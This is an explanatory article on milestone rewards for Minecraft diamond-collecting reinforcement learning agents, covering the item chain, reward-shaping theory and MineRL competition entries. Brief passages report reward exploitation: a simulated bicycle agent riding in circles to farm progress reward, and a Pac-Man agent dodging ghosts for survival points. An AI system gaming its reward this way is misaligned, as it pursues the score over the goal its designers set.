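# Milestone rewards in Minecraft diamond-collecting agents

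## What must an agent do to get a diamond, and why reward it for the steps?

Minecraft is a video game set in a randomly generated world of one-metre blocks, which the player digs up, carries off and turns into tools. The game sets no fixed objective, but since 2019 many AI researchers have set one, which is to start with nothing and obtain a diamond, a rare mineral found deep underground. They use this task to test *agents*, programs that observe a situation and choose actions in it, because an agent must get a long chain of other items first. A *milestone reward* is a number that the task's designer gives the agent for getting one of those earlier items, usually once per attempt. The designer must already know the chain to list the milestones, so an agent that trains on them starts with part of the solution. It is harder to say how large that part is, and published descriptions of the results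 often leave it unclear.

### The chain from logs to the diamond

Minecraft players gather some items from the world, craft others by combining materials in fixed recipes, and smelt a few by heating ore in a furnace. Because tools and recipes require other items, the game's items form an *item hierarchy*, in which each item depends on earlier ones. *MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019) puts the full hierarchy at 371 items. The usual route to a diamond uses twelve, including the diamond. *VistaWise* (2025), a paper on a Minecraft agent, lists how a player gets each one. The recipe quantities below come from *SoMi-ToM* (2025), a test of social reasoning set in the game, and *OmniJARVIS* (2024), which describes another agent. The last column is calculated from the recipes.

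| Item | How the player gets it | Fewest needed for one diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Chop a tree, by hand or with an axe | 3, plus fuel |
| Planks | Craft: 1 log makes 4 | 11, plus fuel |
| Stick | Craft: 2 planks make 4 | 6 |
| Crafting table | Craft: 4 planks | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Craft at the table: 3 planks, 2 sticks | 1 |
| Cobblestone | Mine stone with a wooden pickaxe | 11 |
| Stone pickaxe | Craft at the table: 3 cobblestones, 2 sticks | 1 |
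| Furnace | Craft at the table: 8 cobblestones | 1 |
| Iron ore | Mine with a stone pickaxe | 3 |
| Iron ingot | Smelt iron ore in the furnace, with fuel | 3 |
| Iron pickaxe | Craft at the table: 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks | 1 |
| Diamond | Mine diamond ore with an iron pickaxe | 1 |

The quantities matter as much as the order. Each of the three pickaxes takes two sticks, and sticks are made four at a time, so the player has to make eight, which takes four planks. The crafting table takes another four planks and the wooden pickaxe three. A player who knows the order but gets a number wrong gets stuck. In a sample dialogue from *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (2023), a paper on planning with language models, a plan for getting a diamond fails at the furnace because the inventory holds six cobblestones and the recipe needs eight.

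The order of the steps comes mostly from the rule about tools. According to Fandom's *Iron ore* page, iron ore drops nothing unless it is mined with a stone pickaxe or better, so a player who uses a wooden pickaxe destroys the block and gains no ore. Some steps can be done in a different order. Sticks and the crafting table are both made from planks, and either can come first. The furnace can wait until after the iron ore. Other steps don't appear on any list of items, such as putting the table on the ground, holding the right pickaxe and digging down to the diamonds. The table stays where the player put it, so a player who leaves to look for iron has to go back for it or make another.

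### How long it takes a person

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on an agent that learned from videos of people playing, gives the best human timings. Proficient players took a median of 50 seconds (about 970 actions) to make a crafting table and 2.3 minutes (2,790 actions) to make stone tools. The paper's best-known figure, more than 20 minutes (24,000 actions at 20 actions a second), is for a diamond *pickaxe*. A pickaxe takes three diamonds and two sticks, so this figure overstates the time to a first diamond.

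Later papers often drop the distinction. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the DreamerV3 paper, cites the VPT work for the claim that experienced players need about 20 minutes to obtain diamonds. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (Scheller, Schraner and Vogel, 2020) gives a figure of less than 15 minutes. Ten minutes is little time even for people who know the game. When Baker and colleagues had human players try for a diamond pickaxe in 20-minute episodes, only 15% got a diamond within the first ten minutes. By any of these figures, getting a diamond takes many thousands of actions.

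### Learning from reward

In *reinforcement learning*, nobody shows the agent what to do. The agent acts, the environment returns a number (the *reward*), and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions which tended to precede high rewards become more likely. One attempt, from a fresh world to whatever ends it, is an *episode*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions; researchers write it π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. Scheller and colleagues state the aim in the usual form, as finding the policy that maximises the expected value of

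r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where r_t is the reward at step t and T is the number of steps in the episode. A diamond enters that sum only if the designer pays for it, and so does a log.

Before training, a policy picks its actions more or less at random. It must find some reward by chance before the algorithm has anything to reinforce, and this search through untried behaviour is called *exploration*. A *sparse reward* is zero on almost all steps. If it is sparse enough, the agent can finish training without ever receiving a nonzero reward.

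Guss and colleagues illustrated this difficulty in their 2019 paper with a small experiment in which an agent had to walk to a goal about 64 metres away, guided by a compass. In one version, the agent earned reward only on arrival. In the other, it also earned reward for the distance it closed along the way. This is a simple case of *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards to a task so that an agent learns it faster. After 1,500 episodes of training in each version, DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged 0 in the first and about 56 in the second. Human players scored 100 and 164.

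The two human scores differ by 64, the distance to the goal in metres, so closing that distance seems to be worth about 64 points by itself. An agent could therefore score 56 by walking in roughly the right direction, even if it seldom found the goal. The shaped reward clearly gave the algorithm something to learn from, but we can't tell from the score how often the agent found the goal.

Getting a diamond is a far harder exploration problem than walking to a marked spot. Baker and colleagues calculated the odds of collecting just the first item, a log, by chance. Their agent used the *native human interface*, meaning it played with a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions a second and had to operate the crafting menus. Collecting one log this way takes 60 consecutive attack actions, even when the agent already faces the tree. A random policy that presses the attack button half the time succeeds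 with probability (1/2)^60, or less than one in a billion billion. It would have to keep pressing in front of the tree for about 3.7 billion years on average to get the log.

That number depends heavily on the set-up, because the starting conditions can make an otherwise impossible first step fairly easy. In the wood-chopping task of Guss and colleagues, the agent starts near trees with an iron axe, which cuts wood much faster than bare hands, and a random policy collected nearly four logs per episode.

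Under a *diamond-only reward*, given only for the diamond itself, an untrained agent would have to complete the entire chain by accident before it could begin learning. Guss, Codel and colleagues (2021) judged this practically impossible in *NeurIPS 2019 Competition*, the proposal for the first contest on this task. Diamonds are also about 20 times rarer than iron. Milestone rewards let the agent learn the chain one step at a time. The agent is rewarded for its first log, so it gets better at collecting logs. Once it has logs, a single lucky action can turn them into planks, which earn another reward.

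### The ObtainDiamond environment

Much of the research on diamond-collecting agents uses or builds on the ObtainDiamond environment. It is part of MineRL, a package of Minecraft tasks and recorded human play that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced in 2019. The agent starts each episode at a random place in a new world, with an empty inventory. Twenty times a second, it receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of what a player would see, along with counts of the relevant items it is carrying, and returns an action. The episode ends when the agent gets a diamond, dies, or reaches 18,000 steps, which is 15 minutes of play.

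The agent moves, looks around and attacks much as a person does, but it crafts differently. A human player opens a menu and drags materials into slots with the mouse. ObtainDiamond instead has *abstract crafting actions*, single commands that craft an item if the agent has the ingredients. MineRL's documentation page *General Information* lists thirteen things that the agent can craft or smelt, and eight of them are on the route to the diamond. The other five are torches, coal and three kinds of axe. Minecraft itself has more than 350 crafting recipes, by the count of Hafner and colleagues. So even without the reward, the agent gets a good deal of *designer knowledge*, what the developers knew about solving the task and built into it, through its actions.

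The milestone reward adds the list of steps to the agent's training signal. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021), a report on the 2020 contest, gives the amounts in the second column below. The agent receives each amount once per episode. The other two columns are calculated from those amounts.

| Milestone | Reward | Multiple of the previous reward | Running total |
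|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | – | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Stone (cobblestone) | 16 | 2 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 2 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 1 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 2 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 2 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 2 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 4 | 1,571 |

The rewards in the table mostly double from one item to the next, but there are two ties. The crafting table has the same reward as the stick, and the stone pickaxe has the same reward as the furnace. Neither item in each pair is an ingredient of the other, so the ties may reflect the shape of the hierarchy, though the competition papers offer no explanation. With strict doubling up to the iron pickaxe, that item's reward would be 1,024 instead of 256. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement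 Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) gives a common summary that omits the ties: each item's reward is double the previous one's, except for the diamond's, which is four times the iron pickaxe's.

The reward amounts also allow a rough estimate of how often people get a diamond. Scheller and colleagues report that the human demonstrations for the task average 1,004 points out of 1,571. Nobody can score more than 547 without a diamond, and anyone who gets one by the usual route scores the full 1,571. An average of 1,004 therefore implies that between 45% and 64% of the demonstrations ended with a diamond.

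The rewards indicate which items matter, but not how many the agent needs or how to find them. The first cobblestone earns 16 points and the next ten earn nothing, although the agent needs all eleven to build both the stone pickaxe and the furnace. Hafner and colleagues note that in their version of the task, the agent has to learn for itself to collect some items several times before it can reach the next milestone.

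### Two meanings of "sparse reward"

Researchers routinely describe this reward as sparse, which is literally true. An agent that completes the chain receives twelve rewards in up to 18,000 steps, so the reward can be zero on more than 99.9% of those steps. Newcomers are likely to think "sparse" means that the agent gets nothing until it finds the diamond, but it is also rewarded for earlier milestones in the chain.

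In their 2019 MineRL paper, Guss and colleagues specified a reward of +1 for obtaining the required item, which ended the episode, and mentioned no reward for earlier steps. The proposal for that year's competition, also by Guss and colleagues, added smaller rewards for the prerequisite items but still presented the task as an example of sparse rewards. The MineRL documentation uses "sparse" more narrowly, to distinguish the ordinary version of ObtainDiamond from a "Dense" version. Both versions give the same rewards for the same twelve items, but the ordinary version gives each reward only the first time the agent obtains the item, while the dense version gives it every time.

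Later work adopted the competition's usage. Hafner and colleagues write that they follow MineRL's "sparse reward structure", and explain in the same sentence that it rewards twelve milestones. The PyPI download page for their environment, *Minecraft Diamond Env*, also describes the reward as sparse and lists all the rewarded items directly below. The list tends to appear in a methods section or a documentation page, while the abstract has only the phrase "sparse rewards". Someone who reads only the abstract could think the agent earned nothing before its first diamond, but in the literature on this task the phrase usually means that the agent could earn a reward at each of a dozen named items.

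## What does a milestone reward change about the task?

Milestone rewards make it far easier for an agent to learn to get a diamond. They also change which policy earns the most reward, so an agent can raise its score while finding fewer diamonds. Worked examples show both effects, though they simplify the game a good deal and use mostly made-up numbers.

### Finding the first reward

Suppose that getting a diamond takes twelve steps, one for each milestone. Suppose also that an agent that has mastered the earlier steps completes the next one by chance in 1 episode out of 10, and that it masters a step after a single rewarded success, which is faster than any real agent learns. With milestone rewards, the agent needs ten episodes on average for each step, or about 120 episodes for all twelve. At 15 minutes an episode, that is 30 hours of play.

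Under a diamond-only reward, the agent has to complete all twelve steps by luck in a single episode. The probability of that is (1/10)¹², or one in a trillion, so the first success would take an average of nearly 29 million years of play.

The assumption of instant mastery matters much less than the spacing of the rewards. Even if the agent needed 1,000 successes at each step, milestone rewards would get it to the diamond in about 120,000 episodes, which is still millions of times fewer than a trillion. The table shows what happens to the same idealised agent if the designer rewards only some of the twelve items, evenly spaced along the chain.

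| Items rewarded | Steps per reward | Average number of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 120 |
| 6 | 2 | 600 |
| 4 | 3 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 million |
| 1 (the diamond) | 12 | 1 trillion |

A designer who knew only half of the items would still provide most of the benefit. But milestones can't help with a step that is very unlikely in itself, because the agent gets the reward only after completing the step. A reward for logs would not help Baker and colleagues' random policy, which has a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of getting a log.

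An agent that has found a reward by luck still has to work out which earlier actions led to it. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) analysed this problem separately in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*. They used value iteration, an algorithm that starts with a full model of the environment and repeatedly updates its estimate of the future reward from every state. Each round of updates carries information about a reward one step further back. With a reward only at the goal, the algorithm needs as many rounds as there are steps from start to goal. If it also gets rewards for subgoals that come in a fixed order, it needs only as many rounds as there are steps in the longest stretch without a reward. In the paper's small grid example, the number falls from 8 to 3. This saving is modest compared with the one in the table because value iteration doesn't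 have to find anything by chance.

Zhai and colleagues also trained agents on a small version of Pac-Man, in which the player wins by eating every food pellet. After 1,000 training games, an agent with no reward for pellets won 0.6% of its games, one that earned 1 point per pellet won 78%, and one that earned 10 points won 94%. After 2,500 games, all three won between 96% and 98%. The pellet rewards made learning faster but had little effect on the eventual win rate. However, the Pac-Man agent could occasionally win by chance without them, while a Minecraft agent rewarded only for diamonds has practically no chance of collecting one by luck.

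### Bringing the next reward within range

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less. A reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ of its full value, where γ, the *discount factor*, is slightly below 1. DreamerV3, for example, uses 0.997.

With a discount factor of 0.997 per action, a reward 24,000 actions away is multiplied by 0.997²⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻³². Proficient players took a median of 24,000 actions to make a diamond pickaxe. A larger reward doesn't help much, since MineRL's 1,024 points for a diamond would still shrink to about 5 × 10⁻²⁹. An agent with perfect estimates would prefer that to nothing, but a real agent estimates future reward with a neural network, whose errors are vastly larger.

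At the same discount factor, a reward 333 steps away (about 17 seconds of play) keeps 37% of its value, and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 5%. If twelve milestones were evenly spread over the 24,000 actions, the agent would never be more than 2,000 steps from the next one, so that reward would keep at least about 0.25% of its value. This is more than 10²⁸ times what a diamond 24,000 steps away keeps. The first few milestones are also much closer together than 2,000 steps. Once the agent has an iron pickaxe, only the remaining distance to the diamond matters.

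A designer could raise the discount factor instead. At 0.9999, a reward 24,000 steps away keeps 9% of its value. But the agent's estimates must then cover far more of the future, which makes them noisier and slower to learn.

Milestone rewards only partly fix the agent's short-sightedness. Suppose the agent could take an extra log at the start and avoid a trip back to the surface 5,000 steps later. At a discount factor of 0.997, the benefit of avoiding that trip counts for 0.00003% of its full value when the agent decides whether to take the log. The agent therefore has very little reason to prepare for items much further along, even though it has a good reason to get the next one.

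### Whether the best policy stays the same

Extra rewards can backfire. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts a well-known case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for progress, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of shaping is safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

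F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's own reward. Under the theorem's conditions, this leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chose. It is also essentially the only form of shaping that is safe in every environment.

Milestone rewards look very much like this. Take the diamond's 1,024 points as the task's own reward, and let Φ(s) be the summed weights of the earlier milestones that the agent has reached so far in the episode. The potential starts at 0. With MineRL's weights and the items taken in the usual order, it stands at 163 after the iron ore and 291 after the iron ingot. The difference is 128, exactly the reward for an ingot. On a step without a new milestone, the difference is 0. So the milestone reward is always

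Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

which is the safe form with γ = 1. Even so, the theorem doesn't cover milestone rewards, for two reasons.

One is that the agent keeps its points when the episode ends. If we add up the differences over an episode of N steps, everything in the middle cancels:

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})) = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, so it can't affect which one is best, but Φ(s_N) depends on how the agent played. It is 547 if the agent ended with an iron pickaxe and 19 if it got no further than a wooden one. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that this leftover term can change which policy is best. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between two ways to end an episode. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With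 shaping, the agent prefers the second at any discount factor above about 0.1.

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero whenever an episode ends, including when it runs out of time. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the remedy is needed because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added. ObtainDiamond lets an agent keep its milestone points when the episode ends, but the remedy would take them all back. An agent that died holding an iron pickaxe would lose 547 points on its final step, and only a diamond would leave it with a positive total.

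Discounting is the other reason. With γ below 1, the milestone reward no longer equals the safe form. A little algebra gives

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is the safe shaping reward. The other part is an extra reward on every step for milestones already reached. At a discount factor of 0.997, an agent with all eleven milestones before the diamond receives 0.003 × 547, or about 1.6 points, per step. The sooner it reaches a milestone, the longer it receives this extra reward, so it has an incentive to get the early items quickly even if that makes a diamond less likely.

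The discount factor determines which of the two matters more. Without discounting, there is no wage, and the whole difference comes from the points the agent keeps at the end. With a discount factor of 0.997 and an episode of 18,000 steps, those final 547 points are worth about 2 × 10⁻²¹ when discounted to the start, so practically all of the difference comes from the wage.

Designers can use milestones in the safe form. *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes and Kudenko, 2008) does something similar in a maze where an agent collects six flags and carries them to a goal. In one version the potential was the number of flags collected, and in another it was the number of steps completed in a plan worked out beforehand. Agents learned better with the plan, which also accounted for the order in which to collect the flags.

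The safe form gives the agent less to pursue, though. According to Bahrpeyma, Wiewiora proved in 2003 that for simple table-based learning, this form has the same effect as starting the agent with better guesses about the value of each state. Experience gradually overrides those guesses, whereas a milestone reward stays in the objective permanently. Some researchers deliberately accept a changed objective. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, a 2023 paper, leaves potentials in place at the end of an episode to speed up learning, calls the resulting task "biased", and corrects for the bias in a later stage.

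### A cautious policy and a bold one

Three hypothetical policies illustrate how much this could matter for diamonds. A cautious policy gets an iron pickaxe in 90% of episodes and a diamond in 1%. A bold policy gets the pickaxe in 70% of episodes and a diamond in 4%, perhaps because it spends less time on safety and supplies. An intermediate policy gets the pickaxe in 86% and a diamond in 4%. In every episode without an iron pickaxe, the agent gets no further than a wooden pickaxe.

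Ignoring discounting, the cautious policy's average score with MineRL's weights is

0.89 × 547 + 0.01 × 1,571 + 0.10 × 19 ≈ 504

With equal weights, each milestone is worth one point, as in DreamerV3's version of the task. The three possible totals are then 11, 12 and 5.

| Policy | Iron pickaxe | Diamond | Diamond-only score | Equal-weights score | MineRL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90% | 1% | 0.01 | 10.41 | 504 |
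| Intermediate | 86% | 4% | 0.04 | 10.20 | 514 |
| Bold | 70% | 4% | 0.04 | 9.24 | 430 |

The bold policy finds four times as many diamonds as the cautious one, yet it scores lower under both sets of milestone weights. This is true even with MineRL's rising weights, where the diamond makes up 65% of the maximum score, compared with 8% under equal weights. The bold policy gains a diamond in an extra 3% of episodes but gives up the iron pickaxe in an extra 20%, losing 528 points each time. For the two policies to score the same, a diamond would have to be worth 3,520 points under MineRL's weights, or 40 under equal weights.

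The rising weights do matter in closer cases. The intermediate policy scores higher than the cautious one under MineRL's weights, but lower under equal weights. In general, a riskier policy of this kind scores higher under MineRL's weights if it gains more than about one diamond for every two iron pickaxes it loses. Under equal weights, it has to gain more than six diamonds for every pickaxe it loses.

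The cautious policy is worse than the bold one only if the goal is to collect diamonds, so preferring it isn't necessarily a mistake. Guss and colleagues report that the 2020 competition ranked entries by their average milestone total over 200 episodes, and by that measure the cautious policy would have been better.

The conflict also has limits. The earlier milestones are on the way to the diamond, so an agent that never failed would collect all twelve and get the top score under any positive weights. Zhai and colleagues proved a version of this for environments that have no randomness and in which every route to the goal passes through the same subgoals in the same order. In those environments, rewards for the subgoals still lead the agent along the shortest path. The proof doesn't cover subgoals that the agent can skip.

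In Minecraft, the conflict comes from risk and limited time, and it affects only what the agent does before it has the iron pickaxe. After that, the diamond is the only milestone left, and the agent keeps its earlier points even if it dies looking for one.

### Keeping track of past rewards

All of this assumes that the agent can collect each milestone reward only once per episode. If it could collect a reward repeatedly, it might never move on. Zhai and colleagues give an example with a goal worth 10 points and an intermediate state worth 100 every time the agent enters it. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying there forever is worth 1,000 points, so the agent never goes to the goal. They saw a milder form of this in Pac-Man. When they added a point for every move the player survived, the agent concentrated on dodging the ghost and won only 13% of its games after 2,500 games of training.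 The dense version of ObtainDiamond rewards every copy of an item, so 64 cobblestones are worth as much as a diamond, and getting the diamond ends the episode.

Giving the reward only once per episode avoids this, but it makes the reward depend on the past, while standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that it depends only on the current state and action. For example, an agent might chop one log, turn it into four planks, make a crafting table, put the table down and walk away. Its inventory is empty again and the next tree looks much like the first, but a log that was worth 1 point at the start of the episode is now worth nothing. An agent that goes only by the current image and its inventory can't tell these situations apart, so it will tend to value the log at something in between.

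The solution is to include a record of past milestones in the state. Twelve yes-or-no entries would be enough for ObtainDiamond. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a general tool for this, the *reward machine*, which stores just enough memory to turn a reward that depends on the past into an ordinary one. The potential in the earlier calculation needs the same record, because Φ(s) is a function of the state only if the state includes the milestones reached so far. In Grzes and Kudenko's maze, the state included the agent's position and the flags already collected.

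An agent with a memory can also try to work out from what it has seen which milestones it has already reached. DreamerV3 has such a memory, but Hafner and colleagues also gave it the highest count of each item it had held so far in the episode, so that it could tell which milestones were behind it.

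## How did competition entries divide the task by item?

The MineRL competitions of 2019, 2020 and 2021 gave every team the milestone reward, but the final agents could train for only 8 million game steps, or 444 full episodes of 18,000 steps each. Even an agent that masters each stage of the task after a single success needs about 120 episodes, and real algorithms learn far more slowly. Some stages also come up very rarely. An agent needs only one wooden pickaxe per episode, so it gets at most a few hundred chances to learn how to make one. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, attribute a sharp drop in success at the wooden pickaxe to this rarity. They add that most research entries over the three years used some kind of hierarchy to get around it.

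The teams had over 60 million frames of recorded human play, much more than they had in game time. The winners used these recordings to split the task into pieces, mostly one per item or small group of items, and gave each piece its own controller, a design called a *subtask pipeline*. None of the learned agents described here got a diamond in a competition run, so the scores mostly measure how reliably the agents reached stone tools and iron.

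### Reading subgoals off a player's inventory

Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Deep Q-Network from Imperfect Demonstrations in Minecraft*, describe HDQfD, the 2019 winner. They took the order of the items from recordings of human players, as follows:

1. Go through a player's recording and note when each item appears in the inventory.
2. List the items in that order, merging consecutive gains of the same item into one entry with a quantity.
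3. Add the crafting commands that the player gave along the way.
4. Treat each item entry as a subgoal, which the agent must complete before it moves on.

A year later, Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020) extended their method and called the new version ForgER in *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*. In their example, the extracted sequence starts with 6 logs, 24 planks, a crafting table, 4 sticks and a wooden pickaxe, and continues to the iron pickaxe.

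The quantities reflect one player's habits as well as the recipes. Six logs make 24 planks, more than twice the 11 that the route to a diamond requires. Still, the quantities specify how many of each item to collect, which the milestone reward does not. ForgER's cobblestone subgoal was to collect all 11 blocks the agent needs, and the agent earned an extra reward for each item that counted towards its current subgoal.

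### Training one policy per subgoal

Each HDQfD controller had a neural network that controlled moving, looking around and attacking, and a second part that issued the crafting commands listed in the sequence. The agent therefore did not have to learn which command crafts a pickaxe.

The networks learned by a method called deep Q-learning from demonstrations, or DQfD. A network of this kind estimates Q(s, a), the discounted future reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s, and the agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Training adjusts the estimates to fit the rewards in the data. It also adds a penalty when the network doesn't clearly prefer the action that the human took, written here as h:

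max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, h)

The margin m(a) is zero for the human's action and a fixed positive number, 0.4 in ForgER, for every other action. Suppose the network assigns a value of 5.0 to the human's action and 4.8 to the next-best action. The penalty is 4.8 + 0.4 − 5.0 = 0.2, and it disappears once the value of the human's action is at least 0.4 higher than that of any other action.

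Each network's demonstrations came only from the part of a recording where the player was working on that network's subgoal. The team kept the other parts as additional data but set their rewards to zero, and in ForgER they also switched off the imitation penalty for those parts. A network for mining stone could still learn from them how to get around obstacles or out of water, without learning to chop trees.

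The recordings were imperfect, partly because people make mistakes and partly because the team had simplified the controls. HDQfD could choose among just ten combinations of movement, camera turns and attacking, and it held each choice for four frames, so the team had to translate human play into these ten actions. If a player turned 10 degrees right and 5 degrees up while running forward, this was translated as a 5-degree turn to the right with an attack. These flaws would limit how well an agent could perform by copying the data faithfully.

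The remedy was to phase the recordings out. After an initial period of pure imitation, the agent played the game and stored its own experience separately. In episode k, the share of human data in each training batch was

1 − k/d

until episode d, when it reached zero. If d is 50, human data makes up half of each batch in episode 25 and none of it after episode 50. This schedule doesn't pick out the bad recordings. It drops good and bad ones alike, on the assumption that the agent's own experience will by then be a better guide.

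In the wood-chopping task, where an episode ends at 64 logs, ForgER scored 62 and ordinary DQfD scored 49. Skrynnik and colleagues also compared forgetting with a fixed 10% share of human data. Forgetting helped when they translated human play into seven actions, but made little difference with a better set of ten. This supports their explanation that poor translation was a large part of the problem.

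In the competition itself, though, only the log network learned from its own experience in the game. The team trained the networks for all later items purely on recordings from a companion task whose goal was an iron pickaxe. Because every later item depended on collecting logs, improving the log network raised the whole agent's score across the team's three submissions. With no training in the game, the agent scored 20.72. The score rose to 55.08 after the log network trained for 200 episodes of wood-chopping and 300 of the diamond task, and to the winning 61.61 with more imitation learning beforehand.

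### What happened when the designers edited the chain

Skrynnik and colleagues came closest to testing the extracted order. They ran three agents on the same 1,000 worlds, without the competition's limits on training: the 2019 winner, ForgER with its automatically extracted chain, and ForgER++, whose chain they had modified by hand.

| | 2019 winner | ForgER | ForgER++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a stone pickaxe | 642 | 698 | 751 |
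| Episodes with a furnace | 19 | 48 | 98 |
| Episodes with iron ore | 96 | 109 | 231 |
| Episodes with an iron ingot | 19 | 48 | 98 |
| Episodes with an iron pickaxe | 12 | 43 | 83 |
| Episodes with a diamond | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average score | 57.7 | 74.1 | 104.3 |

The edited chain nearly doubled the number of iron pickaxes, a difference too large to explain by luck in the test worlds. It also produced the only diamond. One success in 1,000 episodes is weak evidence that ForgER++ was better at finding diamonds, and the diamond added only about one point to the average score. But the abstract credits ForgER with mining a diamond and doesn't mention that the agent followed a chain its designers had edited.

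In all three columns, the furnace counts exactly match the ingot counts and are far below the stone pickaxe counts. Apparently the agents built a furnace only when they had ore to smelt. This order, copied from human players, is sensible for getting a diamond, but it misses points because a furnace earns 32 points even if the agent never uses it. If ForgER++ had built a furnace in every episode where it made a stone pickaxe, its average score would have risen by about 21 points without any more diamonds.

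### One policy for the whole chain

Scheller and colleagues, who came third in 2019 with a score of 40.80, didn't divide the task by item. Milani and colleagues list the entry as hierarchical, but Scheller and colleagues describe a single policy network for the whole episode. They simplified the controls, for example by limiting camera turns to 30 degrees left, right, up or down, and removed actions such as sneaking. They also fed the inventory directly to the crafting and smelting outputs, since an agent can craft only what it has ingredients for.

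The network first learned to predict human actions, a method called *behavioural cloning*, and this alone gave an average score of 16.2. The team then trained it by reinforcement learning on the milestone rewards. This at first lowered the score, to an average of 2.9 with the standard algorithm IMPALA. The agent reached early items much more often than late ones, so most of the updates concerned logs and planks. These updates overwrote what the network had learned from people about stone and iron, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

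Four changes raised the average score to 39.9. The agent reused stored experience many times, a separate network estimated future rewards, and an extra term in the training objective kept the policy close to its past behaviour. The team also stopped the algorithm from discouraging actions that had turned out worse than expected, because those expectations were unreliable. Reinforcement learning made the agent more reliable but took it no further along the item chain. Its best episode scored 163 points, the total for reaching iron ore, which the best episode with imitation alone had already scored.

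A subtask pipeline avoids most of this forgetting because training the log network can't damage a separate stone network. That may be part of why HDQfD did better, but the two entries also differed in their algorithms and controls, so the 21-point gap doesn't measure the value of the hierarchy.

### Five agents and a scheduler

In 2020 the organisers disguised the inventory and the actions as unlabelled vectors of 64 numbers, so teams could no longer choose actions by name or read items off the inventory. *SEIHAI* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the entry that ended up first. It came second with a score of 39.55, then moved up when the organisers disqualified the team above it for breaking the rules, as Kanervisto and colleagues report.

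Mao and colleagues split the task themselves, using what they knew about the items, and chose a method for each of five agents:

- The tree-chopping agent learned by reinforcement learning with an algorithm called SQIL, which rewards the agent for staying close to human behaviour.
- The agent for the wooden pickaxe learned by behavioural cloning. It saw only the inventory, since those crafting steps don't require looking at the world.
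- The stone-digging agent learned from recordings with a margin penalty much like HDQfD's.
- The agent for the stone pickaxe and furnace picked at random from a short list of actions that had changed players' inventories at this stage.
- The last agent, responsible for everything from iron ore to the diamond, mixed the stone-digging policy with random actions.

The pipeline also needed a way to decide when to switch agents, so the team trained a *scheduler*, a classifier that predicts from the current state which of the five agents should act. Switching whenever the agent earned a milestone reward would have broken the rules. It would also have failed, because the reward for logs arrives with the first log, but the wooden pickaxe and its crafting table take at least three. To make the scheduler's training data, the team cut each human recording into five stages that they had chosen themselves.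 They placed two of the cuts where the player had enough logs or enough stone to continue, and took those minimum quantities from the recordings.

SEIHAI's failures built up along the chain of items. Over 200 episodes, it got a log in 64%, a wooden pickaxe in 46%, cobblestone in 36% and iron ore in 7%, and it never smelted an ingot. In 72 episodes it didn't find a log, often because it started in a desert, in water or on a cliff.

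### Cutting recordings where the rewards fall

In *JueWu-MC*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2021) describe the 2021 winner, which scored 76.97. They automated the division that Mao and colleagues had made by hand. Their procedure defined an "atomic skill" as one that earns a nonzero reward. It made a separate stage for each reward that took many steps to reach and merged rewards that came close together, as they do when a player crafts one thing after another. This gave seven stages. A high-level controller learned from the recordings to choose a stage based on the inventory vector.

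The designers then chose a training method for each stage. The success rates below cover only episodes in which the agent had completed the earlier stages.

| Stage | How its policy worked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | SQIL, with extra reward for approaching rewarding situations | 92% |
| Wooden pickaxe | Majority vote of ten policies cloned from recordings | 96% |
| Stone | DQfD, trained on recordings only | 96% |
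| Furnace | Random choice among three groups of actions | 87% |
| Iron ore | Reinforcement learning | 46% |
| Iron pickaxe | Random choice among three groups of actions | 11% |
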